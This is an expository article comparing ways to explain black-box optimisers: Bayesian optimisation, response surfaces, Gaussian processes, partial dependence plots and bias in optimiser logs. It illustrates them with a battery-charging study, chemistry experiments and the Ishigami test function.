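# Post hoc explanation of black-box optimisers: surrogate models, response surfaces and feature attribution compared

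## What there is to explain: the objective, the search and the answer

An optimiser is a program that searches for the inputs that make some quantity, called the objective function, as large or as small as possible. For example, it might search for the charging currents that make a battery last longest. In many practical problems, nobody can write the objective function as a formula. It is then a black box, a system whose outputs can be observed for chosen inputs but whose workings are unknown or too complex to read. The optimiser may be a black box too. A post hoc explanation describes how such a system behaves, and is made after the system is built and without changing it. Engineers and machine-learning researchers have both developed ways to produce these explanations. *Interpretable and Explainable Surrogate Modeling for Simulations* (Palar, Saves and colleagues, 2026) describes the two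 fields as having developed largely separately.

In a typical case, *Closed-loop optimization of fast-charging protocols for batteries with machine learning* (Attia, Grover and colleagues, 2020) describes a search for a way to charge a lithium-ion cell to 80% in ten minutes without wearing it out. The team split the charge into four stages, each with its own constant current. Three currents were free, the ten-minute limit fixed the fourth, and a coarse grid of permitted values left 224 candidate protocols. Testing every candidate to failure three times, with 48 cells running in parallel, would have taken about 560 days, whereas the optimiser took 16. Its top-ranked protocol ran at 4.8C, 5.2C, 5.2C and 4.16C, where 1C is the current that fills the cell in an hour. Most published advice was to start high and step down, to avoid deposits of metallic lithium on the graphite electrode. The team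 then ran nine protocols to failure, with five cells each, and the optimiser's top three averaged 895 cycles against 728 for protocols inspired by the literature. In Stanford University's account of the work, Stefano Ermon, one of the senior authors, called the result "something we didn't expect".

The optimiser's output doesn't include a reason why those cells last longer, and the authors only "speculate" that limiting heat matters more for these cells than limiting lithium deposits. Their results are also consistent with other explanations. The longest-lived protocol of the nine, at 912 cycles, ran at 5.2C, 5.2C, 4.8C and 4.16C, so its current never rises. In another, the current fell at every stage, from 6.0C to 3.83C, and the cells still lasted 880 cycles. The three protocols that started at 8.0C did badly (702, 584 and 496 cycles). A falling current therefore doesn't seem to shorten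 a cell's life in itself. A very high first stage or steep changes between stages may do so, but nine protocols are too few to tell.

### How Bayesian optimisation works

That result came from Bayesian optimisation. *Agentic Calibration of Grey-Box Simulation Models* (2026) describes it as the standard framework for black-box objectives that are resource-intensive to evaluate and give no gradient, meaning no direct information about which direction increases the objective. It runs in five steps.

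1. Run some initial trials. Attia and colleagues drew 48 protocols at random.
2. Fit a surrogate model to the results. A surrogate model is a simpler or cheaper model that one fits to the inputs and outputs of another system and studies in its place. Here it is usually a Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives a predicted score and an uncertainty for every point, tried or untried.
3. Find the point with the highest value of the acquisition function, a score that rises both with the predicted result and with the uncertainty. In symbols, $x_{t+1} = \arg\max_x \alpha(x; \mathcal{D})$, where $\alpha$ is the acquisition function and $\mathcal{D}$ the record of trials so far.
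4. Evaluate the real objective at that point, or at a batch of such points.
5. Add the results to the record, refit the surrogate and return to step 3, until the budget runs out.

The battery team ran this loop four times. By the end, they had tested no cells on 117 of the 224 protocols and had used two thirds of the cells on a fifth of the protocols. Each cell ran for only 100 cycles, about four days, and a separate linear model then predicted when it would fail, so the optimiser never received a measured lifetime. In the later check, that model tended to overestimate lifetimes but ranked the protocols well. Any explanation of why the optimiser preferred a protocol is therefore based on predicted lifetimes, and it applies to real cells only as far as those predictions do.

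Chemists run the same loop by hand. In *Discovery of novel glycosylation methods using Bayesian optimization*, Faurschou and Pedersen (2025) varied 11 settings of a reaction that joins a sugar to another molecule, starting with ten random experiments and continuing in batches of five. They found that the choice of lithium salt, together with the other conditions, influences which of two forms the product takes, but they write that the exact role of the salts "remains to be elucidated". Bayesian optimisation changes many settings at once. It is more likely to reach the best conditions than changing one setting at a time, as academic chemists usually do, but the trends are harder to read. Two of the experiments were nearly identical, except that one contained molecular sieves, a drying agent. The share of one form was 69% with the sieves and 18% without. A third experiment, also without sieves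 but with a different acid and main solvent, gave 72%, so the effect of the sieves evidently depended on the other conditions. Statisticians call this an interaction, meaning the part of an effect that arises only when two or more inputs change together.

### Four objects, four questions

"Why this setting?" can be a question about several things. One is the objective function itself, meaning the battery, the reaction or the simulator. The question is then how the score depends on the inputs over a stated range, and a correct answer would hold whichever optimiser was used. Optimisation researchers often picture the objective as a landscape, made up of the candidate solutions, a notion of distance between them and a height for each. *A Flexible and Generic Approach for Explainable Landscape Analysis* (2026) criticises much recent work on measuring such landscapes for serving automation and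 performance prediction more than practitioners' understanding.

The search needs a separate explanation from the objective. *Building Trust in Black-box Optimization* (Nezami and Anahideh, 2026) gives the example of two robot hands, controlled by 14 parameters, that push objects towards a goal. An optimiser proposes a batch of 50 configurations to test, and the engineers want to know why it chose them, including whether they explore new regions or stay close to configurations that worked before. The choice depends on the surrogate and the acquisition function at that moment, including their errors. The optimiser may well propose a point because the surrogate is uncertain there, so a proposal is not necessarily a forecast of success.

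In *Performance and Explainability Requirements of Evolutionary Algorithms in Real-World Physics-Informed Optimization*, Stegherr, Heider and colleagues (2026) collected requirements from domain experts on five engineering and medical-imaging problems. All the experts wanted some explanation of how results came about. For one problem, simulating a drawing robot's arm, they were more interested in the solution than in the process that produced it. They still asked how much of the search space the algorithm had covered, since a well-explored space is a reason to trust that the optimum is a good one.

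The answer an optimiser returns, a single setting, plan or design, also needs explaining. People ask why it beats the alternatives and what would have to change for a different answer to be better. These questions can be hard to answer even when every formula is visible. In a mathematical programme the user writes out the objective and all the constraints, yet Fellahi (2026), in *pyoptexplain*, cites interviews with fifteen developers of such models in which the solver appears as a "magical box". The developers lack an account of which constraints determine the solution and how much loosening one would improve it. In hardware design the answer can be a shape nobody recognises. The Engineer's *AI confounds humans with improved chip designs* quotes Kaushik Sengupta of Princeton on wireless chips that his group designed with deep learning: "Humans cannot really understand them, but they can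 work better". Explaining such answers is also of practical use, because it can reveal that a solution merely exploits an error in the problem definition, as Zhou, Bacardit and colleagues (2024) point out in *Evolutionary Computation and Explainable AI*.

Sometimes the optimiser produces a rule that keeps operating on its own. In the robot-arm problem, the search sets the 50 to 1,500 parameters of a small neural network, which then corrects a physical model of the arm for the friction between pen and paper. No one can say what the individual parameters mean. The question is how such a rule will behave in situations nobody has tried, and knowing why the search selected one set of parameters over another does little to answer it.

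### Four families of method

A response surface is a surrogate model of the objective function over a range of inputs, traditionally a second-degree polynomial. For the battery, it would be a formula that estimates cycle life from the three free currents. Someone can read its coefficients, or plot it and look for ridges and flat areas, to learn which changes to the currents improve cycle life.

Sensitivity analysis measures how much each input matters across the whole range. The common form divides up the variance of the output, and the share that belongs to an input or group of inputs is its sensitivity index. For the battery, it would show how much of the spread in cycle life comes from the first current and how much from the second. Palar and colleagues note that such indices rank inputs well but don't show whether raising an input raises or lowers the output.

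Feature attribution explains one output at a time by scoring how much each input contributed to it, relative to a reference such as an average protocol. The best-known family of methods, SHAP, is based on Shapley values, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint gain among the players.

Distillation trains a student model to reproduce the outputs of a teacher model. If the student is a small decision tree or a short list of rules, people can read it in place of the teacher, so the method is a natural choice for learned rules. However, Palar and colleagues warn that a simple substitute for a strongly nonlinear model can misrepresent it. They also distinguish two uses of the word "surrogate". Engineers usually mean a fast imitation of a slow simulator, which may be as opaque as the simulator itself, whereas in explainable machine learning the word often means a readable proxy.

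### The case for a readable model from the start

Some researchers would rather avoid post hoc explanation by building models that people can read. Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, is the best-known advocate of this approach. Zhou and colleagues report a growing consensus for it where possible, and give two reasons. Post hoc explanations are often local approximations, which rarely capture a model's whole decision process. Because they approximate another model, they can also add errors of their own and distort the logic they are meant to convey.

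*The hidden dimension in nanophotonics design* (Lalanne and Miller, 2026) describes the design of a device for augmented-reality displays that should scatter one wavelength strongly, from many angles, and let everything else through. A computational optimiser produced intricate patterns that worked within 12 degrees of straight on. The designers then used the physics to arrive at simple structures with two parameters, which worked up to 45 degrees. These were worse by the optimiser's objective because they scattered too much background light. But the designers understood where that light came from and added an anti-reflection coating, after which the simple designs did better on every measure. This is a single example, from work in which Miller took part, but the coating was not part of the design the optimiser had been adjusting, and the designers needed to understand the device to think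 of adding one.

Zhou and colleagues reply that a readable model is not always feasible, since some problems need a complex one. A simpler reply for optimisers is that the system often exists already. It has produced the timetable or the chip, people depend on the result, and whoever has to check that result can't replace the optimiser. Part of the black box may also lie outside the optimiser, in the physical world, so a perfectly readable optimiser would have left Attia and colleagues just as unsure why their cells lasted. Rudin's argument seems to me strongest for learned rules, where a readable rule might work as well, and weakest for objective functions that nobody designed.

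A formula can be easy to read but hard to understand. Palar and colleagues mention the Lorenz system, a few short equations whose behaviour is chaotic and unintuitive. Formulas with much simpler behaviour can also be hard to interpret.

### A test function with known answers

Comparing methods of explanation requires a problem on which the right answers are known. The Ishigami function, a standard test case in sensitivity analysis, has three inputs:

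$$f(x_1, x_2, x_3) = 7\sin^2 x_2 + \sin x_1 + 0.1\,x_3^4 \sin x_1$$

The inputs are independent and uniform between −π and π. The mean of this test function is 3.5, because $\sin x_1$ averages to zero, which removes the last two terms, and $\sin^2 x_2$ averages to one half. The $x_2$ term contributes 49/8, or 6.125, to the variance. The other two terms combine into $(1 + 0.1x_3^4)\sin x_1$, whose variance is $1/2 + \pi^4/50 + \pi^8/1800$, about 7.72. Since $x_2$ is independent of the other inputs, the total variance is the sum of the two parts, 13.84. The maximum is $8 + 0.1\pi^4$, or 17.74. The function reaches it at (π/2, π/2, π), and also where $x_2$, $x_3$ or both have the opposite sign. The best values of $x_3$ are at the ends of its range, so a wider range would raise the maximum.

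Suppose an optimiser returns (π/2, π/2, π) and we want to know which input mattered most. One way to find out is to set each input to zero in turn and leave the other two unchanged. The score falls by 10.74 for $x_1$, 9.74 for $x_3$ and 7 for $x_2$, which ranks $x_1$ first and $x_2$ last. But these losses add up to 27.48, far more than the whole score, because 9.74 of the score depends on $x_1$ and $x_3$ together and is counted in both their losses. Over the whole range, $x_3$ can look irrelevant, because the score averaged over the other two inputs is 3.5 whatever value $x_3$ takes. And if an optimiser's trials all fell near $x_1 = 0$, they would provide almost no evidence that $x_3$ had any effect.

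## Fitting a response surface to the objective

An analyst who can choose the trial points can plan them to help explain the objective. The usual procedure is to set a range for each input, choose a design (the list of points to try), fit a surrogate to the results, and check the surrogate on points not used in the fit before interpreting it. An optimiser's own trials are less suitable because they cluster where it predicted good scores.

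The procedure grew out of industrial chemistry. Box and Wilson (1951), in *On the Experimental Attainment of Optimum Conditions*, reported several years of work by a statistician and a chemist on finding the best conditions for chemical processes. They believed the methods would also help in other fields where experiments are run in sequence and the error is fairly small. Box, in *Product Design with Response Surface Methods*, later contrasted this approach with the "one-shot" experiment, which experimenters plan entirely in advance, when they know least. In a factory, results often came back within days or even minutes, so each small experiment could guide the next. Box and Wilson fitted a formula to find better operating conditions, but it also describes how the result depends on the inputs.

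### Choosing the ranges and the trial points

Experimenters first choose a range for each input, because everything the surface shows is relative to those ranges. They then usually rescale each input so that its range runs from −1 to 1, which they call coding. Lenth's *Response-Surface Methods in R, Using rsm*, a guide to a software package, explains that the direction in which a fitted surface rises fastest depends on the units of the inputs, and that coding gives each input an equal share in determining that direction. The choice of range still matters after coding, and an engineer who doubles the range of one input may well make that input look more important.

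A factorial design includes every combination of a few levels of each input. With two levels and $k$ inputs, it needs $2^k$ trials. When each input of the test function is set to −π/2 or π/2, the eight trials score 8.61 if $x_1$ is high and 5.39 if it is low, whatever the other two inputs are, so $x_2$ and $x_3$ appear to have no effect. One more trial at the centre of the range scores 0, where a surface without curvature would score 7, the average of the corners. The surface is therefore curved, but the centre point can't show which input causes the curvature.

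Three levels per input would show that, but testing every combination takes $3^k$ trials for $k$ inputs, which is 27 for three inputs and 177,147 for the eleven in the glycosylation experiments. Box and Wilson's central composite design needs fewer trials. It combines the corners of a two-level design with two points on each axis and some trials at the centre, which makes 15 distinct settings for three inputs. The experimenter can run the corners first and add the axis points only if the results show curvature. With more inputs, a well-chosen fraction of the corners is enough. One of Lenth's designs handles five inputs in 33 trials.

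Regular designs can miss all of the test function's variation. A three-level design over its full range would naturally use −π, 0 and π, where the sine is zero. All 27 trials therefore score exactly 0, as do the 15 trials of a central composite design with its axis points on the same levels, and an experimenter would conclude that the function is constant.

A Latin hypercube avoids this kind of coincidence. For $n$ trials, it divides each input's range into $n$ equally likely intervals and places one trial in each interval of every input, so 30 trials test 30 different values of each input. Palar and colleagues describe refinements that also keep the points far apart or use sequences built to leave few gaps. These space-filling designs suit computer simulations, because repeating a trial in a deterministic simulator gives the same answer and adds no information. In a noisy laboratory, repeated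 trials are the standard way to separate a real effect from chance.

### The second-degree polynomial

The classical response surface is

$$\hat{y}(x) = \beta_0 + \sum_{j=1}^{k}\beta_j x_j + \sum_{j=1}^{k}\beta_{jj}x_j^2 + \sum_{i<j}\beta_{ij}x_i x_j .$$

A full quadratic in $k$ inputs has one constant, $k$ slopes, $k$ squared terms and $k(k-1)/2$ interaction terms, for a total of $(k+1)(k+2)/2$ coefficients. That is 10 for three inputs and 78 for eleven, and the design needs at least as many distinct points. Least squares then finds the coefficients that minimise the sum of squared errors. Taylor's theorem justifies such a simple formula, because a low-degree polynomial approximates any smooth function well over a small enough region.

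Lenth works through a chemical reaction with two inputs, time and temperature. The first seven runs were four corners and three repeats at the centre. A flat plane fitted them badly. The repeats gave yields of 83.9, 84.3 and 84.0, so chance variation was small, but the plane predicted 82.8 there. A lack-of-fit test compares the model's errors with the scatter between repeats in this way. Seven more runs, on the axes and at the centre, made it possible to fit all the second-degree terms, and the lack of fit disappeared. The new runs also gave yields about 4.5 lower at the same settings, so the model needed a separate term for the batch. Without that term, some of the difference between batches could have been mistaken for an effect of time or temperature.

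To read the surface, one writes it as $\hat{y}(x) = \beta_0 + b^\top x + x^\top B x$. Here $b$ holds the slopes, and $B$ is a symmetric matrix with the squared terms' coefficients on its diagonal and half of each interaction coefficient off it. At a stationary point the surface is level in every direction, which happens where $2Bx + b = 0$, so

$$x_s = -\tfrac{1}{2}B^{-1}b .$$

The signs of the eigenvalues of $B$ determine what kind of point the stationary point is. Each eigenvalue measures the curvature along the direction of its eigenvector. If all are negative, the point is a maximum; if all are positive, it is a minimum; and if the signs differ, it is a saddle, which rises in some directions and falls in others. In the chemical example the eigenvalues are −0.92 and −1.32, so the stationary point is a maximum. It lies well inside the region tried, at a time of about 87 and a temperature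 of about 177, but Lenth still recommends collecting some data there to make sure.

Another of Lenth's examples, on paper helicopters, shows why the coefficients need to be read together. The experimenters varied the area and shape of the wings and the width and length of the body to keep the helicopter in the air for as long as possible. The slope for wing area is −0.08, indistinguishable from zero. But wing area interacts strongly with the other three inputs. Those interactions have coefficients of −2.9, −3.8 and 4.4, while the largest slope for any input is 6.1 in absolute value. Anyone who looked only at the slopes would drop an input that matters a good deal. The stationary point of the fitted surface is a saddle, so the useful result is the direction of the rising ridge through it, and the experimenters ran further tests along that ridge.

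An eigenvalue close to zero indicates a ridge, along which the score hardly changes. This can be useful, since the user may choose among almost equally good settings by cost or convenience, but it makes the stationary point unreliable because computing $B^{-1}$ involves dividing by the eigenvalues. In Lenth's data on carbon monoxide from an engine, the eigenvalues are 0.19 and −8.89, and the formula puts the stationary point at about (−15, 15) in coded units, although the trials covered only −1 to 1. The software sets such small eigenvalues to zero and reports the nearest point on the ridge instead.

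### The quadratic fit to the test function

Suppose that trials of the test function are so plentiful, and so evenly spread over its range, that the choice of design no longer matters. The best second-degree polynomial is then

$$\hat{y} = 4.16 + 0.896\,x_1 - 0.202\,x_2^2 .$$

The other seven coefficients are zero. The input $x_3$ drops out because it acts only through $0.1x_3^4 \sin x_1$, which is positive for half the values of $x_1$ and equally negative for the other half. The interaction term $x_1x_3$ can't capture this effect either, because the effect is the same for $x_3$ and $-x_3$. Capturing any of it would require a third-degree term, $x_1x_3^2$.

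This polynomial explains 22% of the function's variance. $x_1$ accounts for 88% of that share, $x_2$ for 12% and $x_3$ for none. The matrix $B$ has a single non-zero eigenvalue, −0.202, so the polynomial has no stationary point, only a ridge that rises with $x_1$ to the edge of the range. The polynomial's predicted maximum is therefore at $x_1 = π$ and $x_2 = 0$, with any value of $x_3$.

| Point $(x_1, x_2, x_3)$ | Polynomial's prediction | True value |
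|---|---|---|
| (π, 0, any), the polynomial's choice | 6.98 | 0 |
| (π/2, π/2, 0) | 5.07 | 8 |
| (π/2, π/2, π), a true maximum | 5.07 | 17.74 |
| (−π/2, 0, π), a true minimum | 2.76 | −10.74 |

The recommended setting is worse than a random one, which would score 3.5 on average. A reader could not tell this from the formula, which is short and readable. Its coefficients are also correct, in the sense that no other second-degree polynomial fits better over this range.

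A held-out check does give it away. One tries $m$ fresh points, which played no part in the fitting, and computes the root mean square error,

$$\text{RMSE} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\big(y_i - \hat{y}(x^{(i)})\big)^2} .$$

This polynomial's error at fresh points is about 3.29. Predicting 3.5 everywhere would give an error of 3.72, so the surface is only slightly better than a constant. Errors at the original trials are a poor substitute, because a polynomial with ten coefficients fitted to ten trials will normally pass through all ten exactly, whatever the function is. Cross-validation, which leaves out each trial in turn and predicts it from the rest, is better, but it would report zero error for the design whose trials all return 0. The fresh points should lie off the pattern of the original design, and if the surface is to justify a particular setting, one of them should be that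 setting. Here that trial would return 0 instead of the predicted 6.98.

Box and Wilson would have fitted a series of local polynomials rather than one over the whole range. *Historical Perspective*, the opening chapter of a textbook on surrogates, says the classical method fits a plane locally, moves in the direction of steepest ascent, fits again, and uses a second-degree surface only near the top. From the centre of the test function, the method moves along $x_1$ to π/2, then along $x_2$ to π/2, and stops at a score of 8. Changing $x_3$ from 0 to 1 at that point adds only 0.1, so the local surface would again give $x_3$ no importance. At the true maximum, with $x_3$ at π, the score falls at a rate of 12.4 per unit as $x_3$ moves inwards, so a local surface there would be steepest along $x_3$. Both surfaces are accurate for their own regions. The chapter also criticises the method for depending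 on the instincts of experienced practitioners, which sometimes leads separate analyses of the same problem to different conclusions.

### Gaussian processes

A Gaussian process needs no fixed formula for the surface. It assumes that similar inputs give similar scores, and a function called the kernel states how similar. A common choice is

$$k(x, x') = \tau^2 \exp\Big(-\sum_{j}\frac{(x_j - x'_j)^2}{\theta_j}\Big).$$

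Here $\tau^2$ sets how widely the scores vary, and $\theta_j$ sets how far apart two points must be along input $j$ before their scores become unrelated. A large fitted $\theta_j$ means that the score hardly changes along that input, and some analysts use these values to discard inputs.

Suppose there are $n$ trials, with results $y$ measured from a central value such as their average. Let $K$ be the table of kernel values between every pair of trials, $k_x$ the list of kernel values between a new point $x$ and each trial, and $\eta$ the variance of the noise. The score at $x$ then has a normal distribution with mean and variance

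$$\mu(x) = k_x^\top (K + \eta I)^{-1} y, \qquad \sigma^2(x) = k(x,x) - k_x^\top (K + \eta I)^{-1} k_x .$$

The predicted mean is a weighted sum of the observed results. For example, suppose a single noise-free trial scored 1, and $\tau^2$ and $\theta$ both equal 1. One unit away, the kernel is 0.37, so the predicted score is 0.37 and the variance is $1 - 0.37^2$, or 0.86. Four units away, the kernel is nearly zero, so the prediction returns to the central value with the full variance of 1.

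Far from any trial, a polynomial runs off towards large positive or negative values, which at least looks suspicious, whereas a Gaussian process levels off. A flat stretch in the Gaussian process's mean may therefore mean either that the input has no effect there or that nobody has run a trial there. The two cases can be distinguished by the variance, which is higher where there are no trials.

The predicted variance can also be wrong, and held-out points can test it. *Gaussian Process Regression*, a later chapter of the same textbook, fits eight points on the curve $5\sin x$ with $\tau^2$ fixed at 1. The predicted curve is almost perfect, but the error bars are too narrow, and the true curve falls outside them near the ends. Estimating $\tau^2$ from the data corrects this. *Surrogate Modeling and Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Complex Systems* (Saves, Palar and colleagues, 2025)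 recommends a score for detecting such faults. To compute it, divide each squared held-out error by the variance predicted for that point, average the ratios, and take the absolute value of the logarithm. The ideal score is zero. If the errors are typically twice the predicted standard deviation, the average ratio is about 4 and the score about 1.39. Because the score is an absolute value, only the average ratio shows whether the predicted variances were too small or too large.

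A bad design can also make the variance misleading. When $\tau^2$ is fixed, $\sigma^2(x)$ depends only on where the trials are, not on their results. The usual estimate of $\tau^2$, $y^\top C^{-1}y/n$, does depend on the results, where $C$ is the kernel table without its scale. But for the design on which every trial of the test function scores 0, this estimate is also 0, so the Gaussian process would predict 0 everywhere with zero variance.

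*Gaussian Process Regression* names two serious practical problems with the method. The formulas require inverting an $n \times n$ matrix, which takes a lot of computation. The standard kernel also depends only on the distance between points, which amounts to assuming that the function varies equally quickly everywhere. The test function breaks this assumption because $0.1x_3^4$ grows by 0.1 as $x_3$ goes from 0 to 1, and by 7.6 as it goes from $\pi - 1$ to $\pi$.

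### Partial dependence plots and individual curves

A Gaussian process has no short list of coefficients to read, so people plot its predictions. With two inputs, one contour map shows the whole predicted surface. *Historical Perspective* illustrates the difficulty of plotting more inputs with a nine-input formula for the weight of a light aircraft's wing. Mapping all 36 pairs of inputs on 100 by 100 grids takes 360,000 evaluations, or 100 hours for a simulator that needs one second per run. A surrogate makes the evaluations fast, but each map still holds the other seven inputs at one chosen setting, and a different setting might give a different map.

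A partial dependence plot averages over the other inputs instead of fixing them. For an input $x_S$, with $x_C$ standing for all the rest, it shows

$$f_S(x_S) = \mathbb{E}_{x_C}\big[f(x_S, x_C)\big] \approx \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\hat{f}\big(x_S, x_C^{(i)}\big).$$

In practice, one takes $N$ points, sets $x_S$ to the same value in all of them, averages the surrogate's predictions, and repeats this for other values across the range. For the test function, the exact curves are $3.5 + 2.95\sin x_1$ for $x_1$ and $7\sin^2 x_2$ for $x_2$. They peak at $x_1 = \pi/2$ and $x_2 = \pm\pi/2$, which match the coordinates of the true maximum, so they locate it much better than the polynomial does. The curve for $x_3$ is flat at 3.5.

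That flat line is a correct average but a very misleading guide to the maximum, where $x_3$ supplies 9.74 of the 17.74. Goldstein, Kapelner and colleagues (2013), in *Peeking Inside the Black Box*, proposed plotting the $N$ curves separately instead of averaging them into a partial dependence plot. Each curve shows how the prediction changes with $x_S$ at one setting of the other inputs. For $x_3$ in the test function, the curve with $x_1 = x_2 = \pi/2$ climbs from 8 to 17.74 as $x_3$ goes from 0 to π. With $x_1$ at −π/2, the curve falls by the same 9.74, and with $x_1$ at 0 it is flat. For every curve that rises, another falls equally far, so they cancel in the average.

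Goldstein and colleagues built a similar case to show that this happens with fitted models too. In their simulated data, the output falls with one input when a second input is negative and rises equally steeply when the second is positive. They fitted a model made of many decision trees to 1,000 points. The partial dependence plot suggested no meaningful relationship, while the individual curves formed two clear groups, one sloping up and one down. On real data about Boston house prices, the average curve for the age of the homes was nearly flat, but the individual curves diverged by up to about 14% of the price range. Colouring the curves by number of rooms showed that predicted prices tended to rise with age in districts with larger homes and fall elsewhere.

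Shifting all the curves to start from the same point makes differences in slope easier to see. On the test function, the shifted curves for $x_3$ would fan out from zero at $x_3 = 0$, and colouring them by $x_1$ would show that $x_1$ controls the spread. Plotting the slope of each curve tests for interactions more directly. If an input has no interactions, its curves differ only in height, as those for $x_2$ do, so their slopes are identical. A partial dependence plot alone cannot establish that an input has no interactions.

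Both kinds of plot assume that the inputs can vary independently. The experimenter can usually arrange this, but not always. In the battery experiments, the ten-minute limit ties the fourth current to the other three, so a curve for the first current also includes the effect of changing the fourth. When inputs are strongly correlated, the plots may rely on predictions for combinations that could never occur. Palar and colleagues suggest accumulated local effects for such cases. This method averages the change in the prediction over each small step of an input, using only values of the other inputs that are realistic at that step, and adds up the averages. Because it still averages, it also gives a flat line for $x_3$ in the test function.

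Individual curves also can't show effects that are missing from the surrogate. Every curve for $x_3$ drawn from the second-degree polynomial is flat, because the polynomial contains no $x_3$. A reader who drew these curves as a safeguard without first checking the fit would become more confident in the wrong conclusion that $x_3$ has no effect.

### Current practice

Palar and colleagues' 2026 survey of surrogates for simulations describes a more automated version of this sequence. Analysts start from a space-filling design, fit a flexible model such as a Gaussian process, a set of decision trees or a neural network, and often add trials where the model is most uncertain. They then commonly use partial dependence plots and individual curves, which take little statistics to understand. No type of surrogate is best for every problem. Smooth models are easier to explain, and the stepped predictions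 of decision trees can produce jumps that have no physical meaning. Yet in one antenna problem with 13 inputs, a set of trees did better than a Gaussian process. Palar and colleagues stress that any explanation describes the surrogate, and applies to the simulator only where the surrogate is accurate. They also find that few people have yet combined explanation and design optimisation systematically.

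Saves and colleagues, whose team overlaps with the survey's, are more critical of current practice. They object that analysts usually choose a surrogate only for its accuracy, although equally accurate models can give quite different accounts of which inputs matter. For simulators with randomness, such as models of many interacting people, standard workflows can't separate the simulator's noise from the surrogate's error, so an explanation may describe noise. The workflows also handle categories badly. A choice such as the lithium salt in the glycosylation experiments has no natural order, and encoding it as a number or a row of yes-or-no inputs can distort the explanation.

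Their remedy for the first of these problems is to fit several surrogates, compare the explanations, and run more trials where they disagree. This is sensible and takes little extra work once the trials exist. Disagreement shows that at least one explanation is wrong, but agreement is weaker evidence because the surrogates are usually fitted to the same trials. For example, a polynomial, a Gaussian process and a set of trees fitted to the 27 trials of the test function that all score 0 would all indicate that no input matters.

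## Using the optimiser's own record of trials

Often the search has used up the evaluation budget, so there can be no fresh design and only the log of settings tried and their scores is available. *Towards explainable automated machine learning* (Moosbauer, 2023) describes two ways of explaining a search from this log. The first is to plot the trials directly, which adds no estimation error but leaves the reader to spot the patterns, and this is hard with many inputs. The second is to fit a surrogate to the log, or reuse the optimiser's own, and apply partial dependence plots or other methods to it. Reuse is convenient after Bayesian optimisation, which already provides a fitted Gaussian process, but that surrogate was fitted only to trials the optimiser chose.

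### Why the log is a biased sample

A good optimiser tries promising regions often and others hardly at all. The battery search, for example, saved time by leaving more than half of its protocols untested. A surrogate fitted to such a record has little data in the neglected regions. A partial dependence plot usually gives every part of the range equal weight, so the surrogate's poorly supported predictions count as much as its well-supported ones.

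Suppose the logged trials for the test function have settled at $x_1 = \pi/2$, while $x_2$ and $x_3$ still vary over their full ranges. The function is then $1 + 7\sin^2 x_2 + 0.1x_3^4$. The $x_2$ term contributes 6.125 (48%) to the remaining variance and the $x_3$ term 6.75 (52%). The input $x_1$ seems not to matter, because it never changes. Now suppose that all three inputs have settled within 0.3 of the maximum at (π/2, π/2, π). About 95% of the variance is then due to $x_3$, since the function is level along $x_1$ and $x_2$ at that point and steep along $x_3$. These figures are correct for the regions they describe, but not for the whole range.

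Some of the unevenness comes from the optimiser's preference for uncertain regions rather than from good scores. A Gaussian process's predictions tend to be more uncertain near the edges of the ranges, where there are trials on only one side, and many acquisition functions favour points with uncertain predictions. According to *Boundary Variance Inflation Causes Acquisition Bias in Gaussian Processes* (2026), the resulting bias towards the edges persists in realistic searches on standard test functions. A cluster of trials at an edge is therefore weak evidence that settings there score well, and the recorded scores are a better guide.

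### Confidence bands and regional plots

In *Explaining Hyperparameter Optimization via Partial Dependence Plots* (2021), Moosbauer, Herbinger and colleagues measured how much this bias distorts explanations and proposed a remedy. They studied hyperparameter tuning, the choice of settings such as the learning rate that a developer fixes before training a model. The objective is the model's error, so lower values are better.

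They first used a synthetic function with 3, 5 and 8 inputs, allowing 80, 150 and 250 evaluations, and repeated every search 30 times. By changing how much weight the acquisition function gave to uncertainty, they made the optimiser explore more or less widely. They measured the unevenness of each log by its maximum mean discrepancy from a uniform sample:

$$\text{MMD}^2 = \overline{k(x,x')} + \overline{k(y,y')} - 2\,\overline{k(x,y)} .$$

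Here $x$ and $x'$ are different points in the log, $y$ and $y'$ are different points drawn uniformly, the bars denote averages over pairs, and $k$ is a similarity that shrinks with distance. The measure is near zero for an even log and grows as the trials cluster. With three inputs, it was 0.18 for the most exploratory searches and 0.56 for the greediest. Each explanation was scored by how probable the true partial dependence curve was, given the estimated curve and its uncertainty. More even logs gave better scores and less uncertain estimates.

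The remedy starts from the surrogate's own variance and works as follows.

1. Choose the input to plot, $x_S$, and a grid of values for it. Draw $n$ random settings of the other inputs, $x_C^{(i)}$. The team used 20 grid values and 1,000 settings.
2. At each grid value, average the surrogate's predictions, which gives the usual curve. Average its variances too:
$$\hat{s}_S^2(x_S) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sigma^2\big(x_S, x_C^{(i)}\big).$$
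3. Draw a 95% confidence band, which extends $1.96\,\hat{s}_S$ above and below the curve.
4. For each random setting, plot the variance against $x_S$. Then divide the settings in two by a threshold on one of the other inputs, choosing the input and threshold that make the variance curves within each group most alike. The criterion is the sum, over both groups and all grid values, of the squared distances between the curves and their group's average.
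5. Split the groups again in the same way, up to a chosen number of splits, and read the plot for the region that contains the best setting found.

The band differs from the spread of the individual curves. If a surrogate predicted the same value everywhere with a variance of 100, the individual curves would coincide, which could look like certainty, but the band would extend 19.6 in each direction.

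The optimiser's trials on the test function settled at $x_1 = \pi/2$, so two splits on $x_1$ could isolate a slice around that value. In this slice, the partial dependence curve for $x_3$ should climb from about 4.5 to about 14.2 as $x_3$ goes from 0 to π, with a narrow band. Outside the slice, the band would be wide. The method can't recover the effect of $x_1$, because it never splits on the input being plotted. The curve for $x_1$ would have a narrow band near π/2 and a wide one everywhere else, which would at least show that this effect can't be estimated from the log.

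The second experiment covered 35 classification tasks. On each, the optimiser tuned seven hyperparameters of a neural network with 200 evaluations, again with 30 repeats. To calculate true curves, Moosbauer and colleagues replaced the network's real results with predictions from a random forest (a set of decision trees) fitted to 2,000 recorded configurations per task, so the "true" curves also come from a surrogate. After six splits, the bands in the region with the best setting were on average 30 to 52% narrower than the bands for the whole range, depending on the hyperparameter. The score for agreement with the true curve improved by 12 to 25%. Using an equally large neighbourhood of the best setting instead narrowed the bands by only 8 to 23% and barely changed the agreement.

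One run on the "shuttle" dataset shows what can go wrong without the remedy. The estimated error rose with the maximum number of units in the network, while the true error fell. A developer who trusted the estimate would have chosen smaller networks, which on average made more errors. The band for the whole range was wide enough to show that the estimated trend was unreliable, but it didn't show the true trend. In the region found by splitting, the band was 62% narrower and agreement with the true curve was 49% better.

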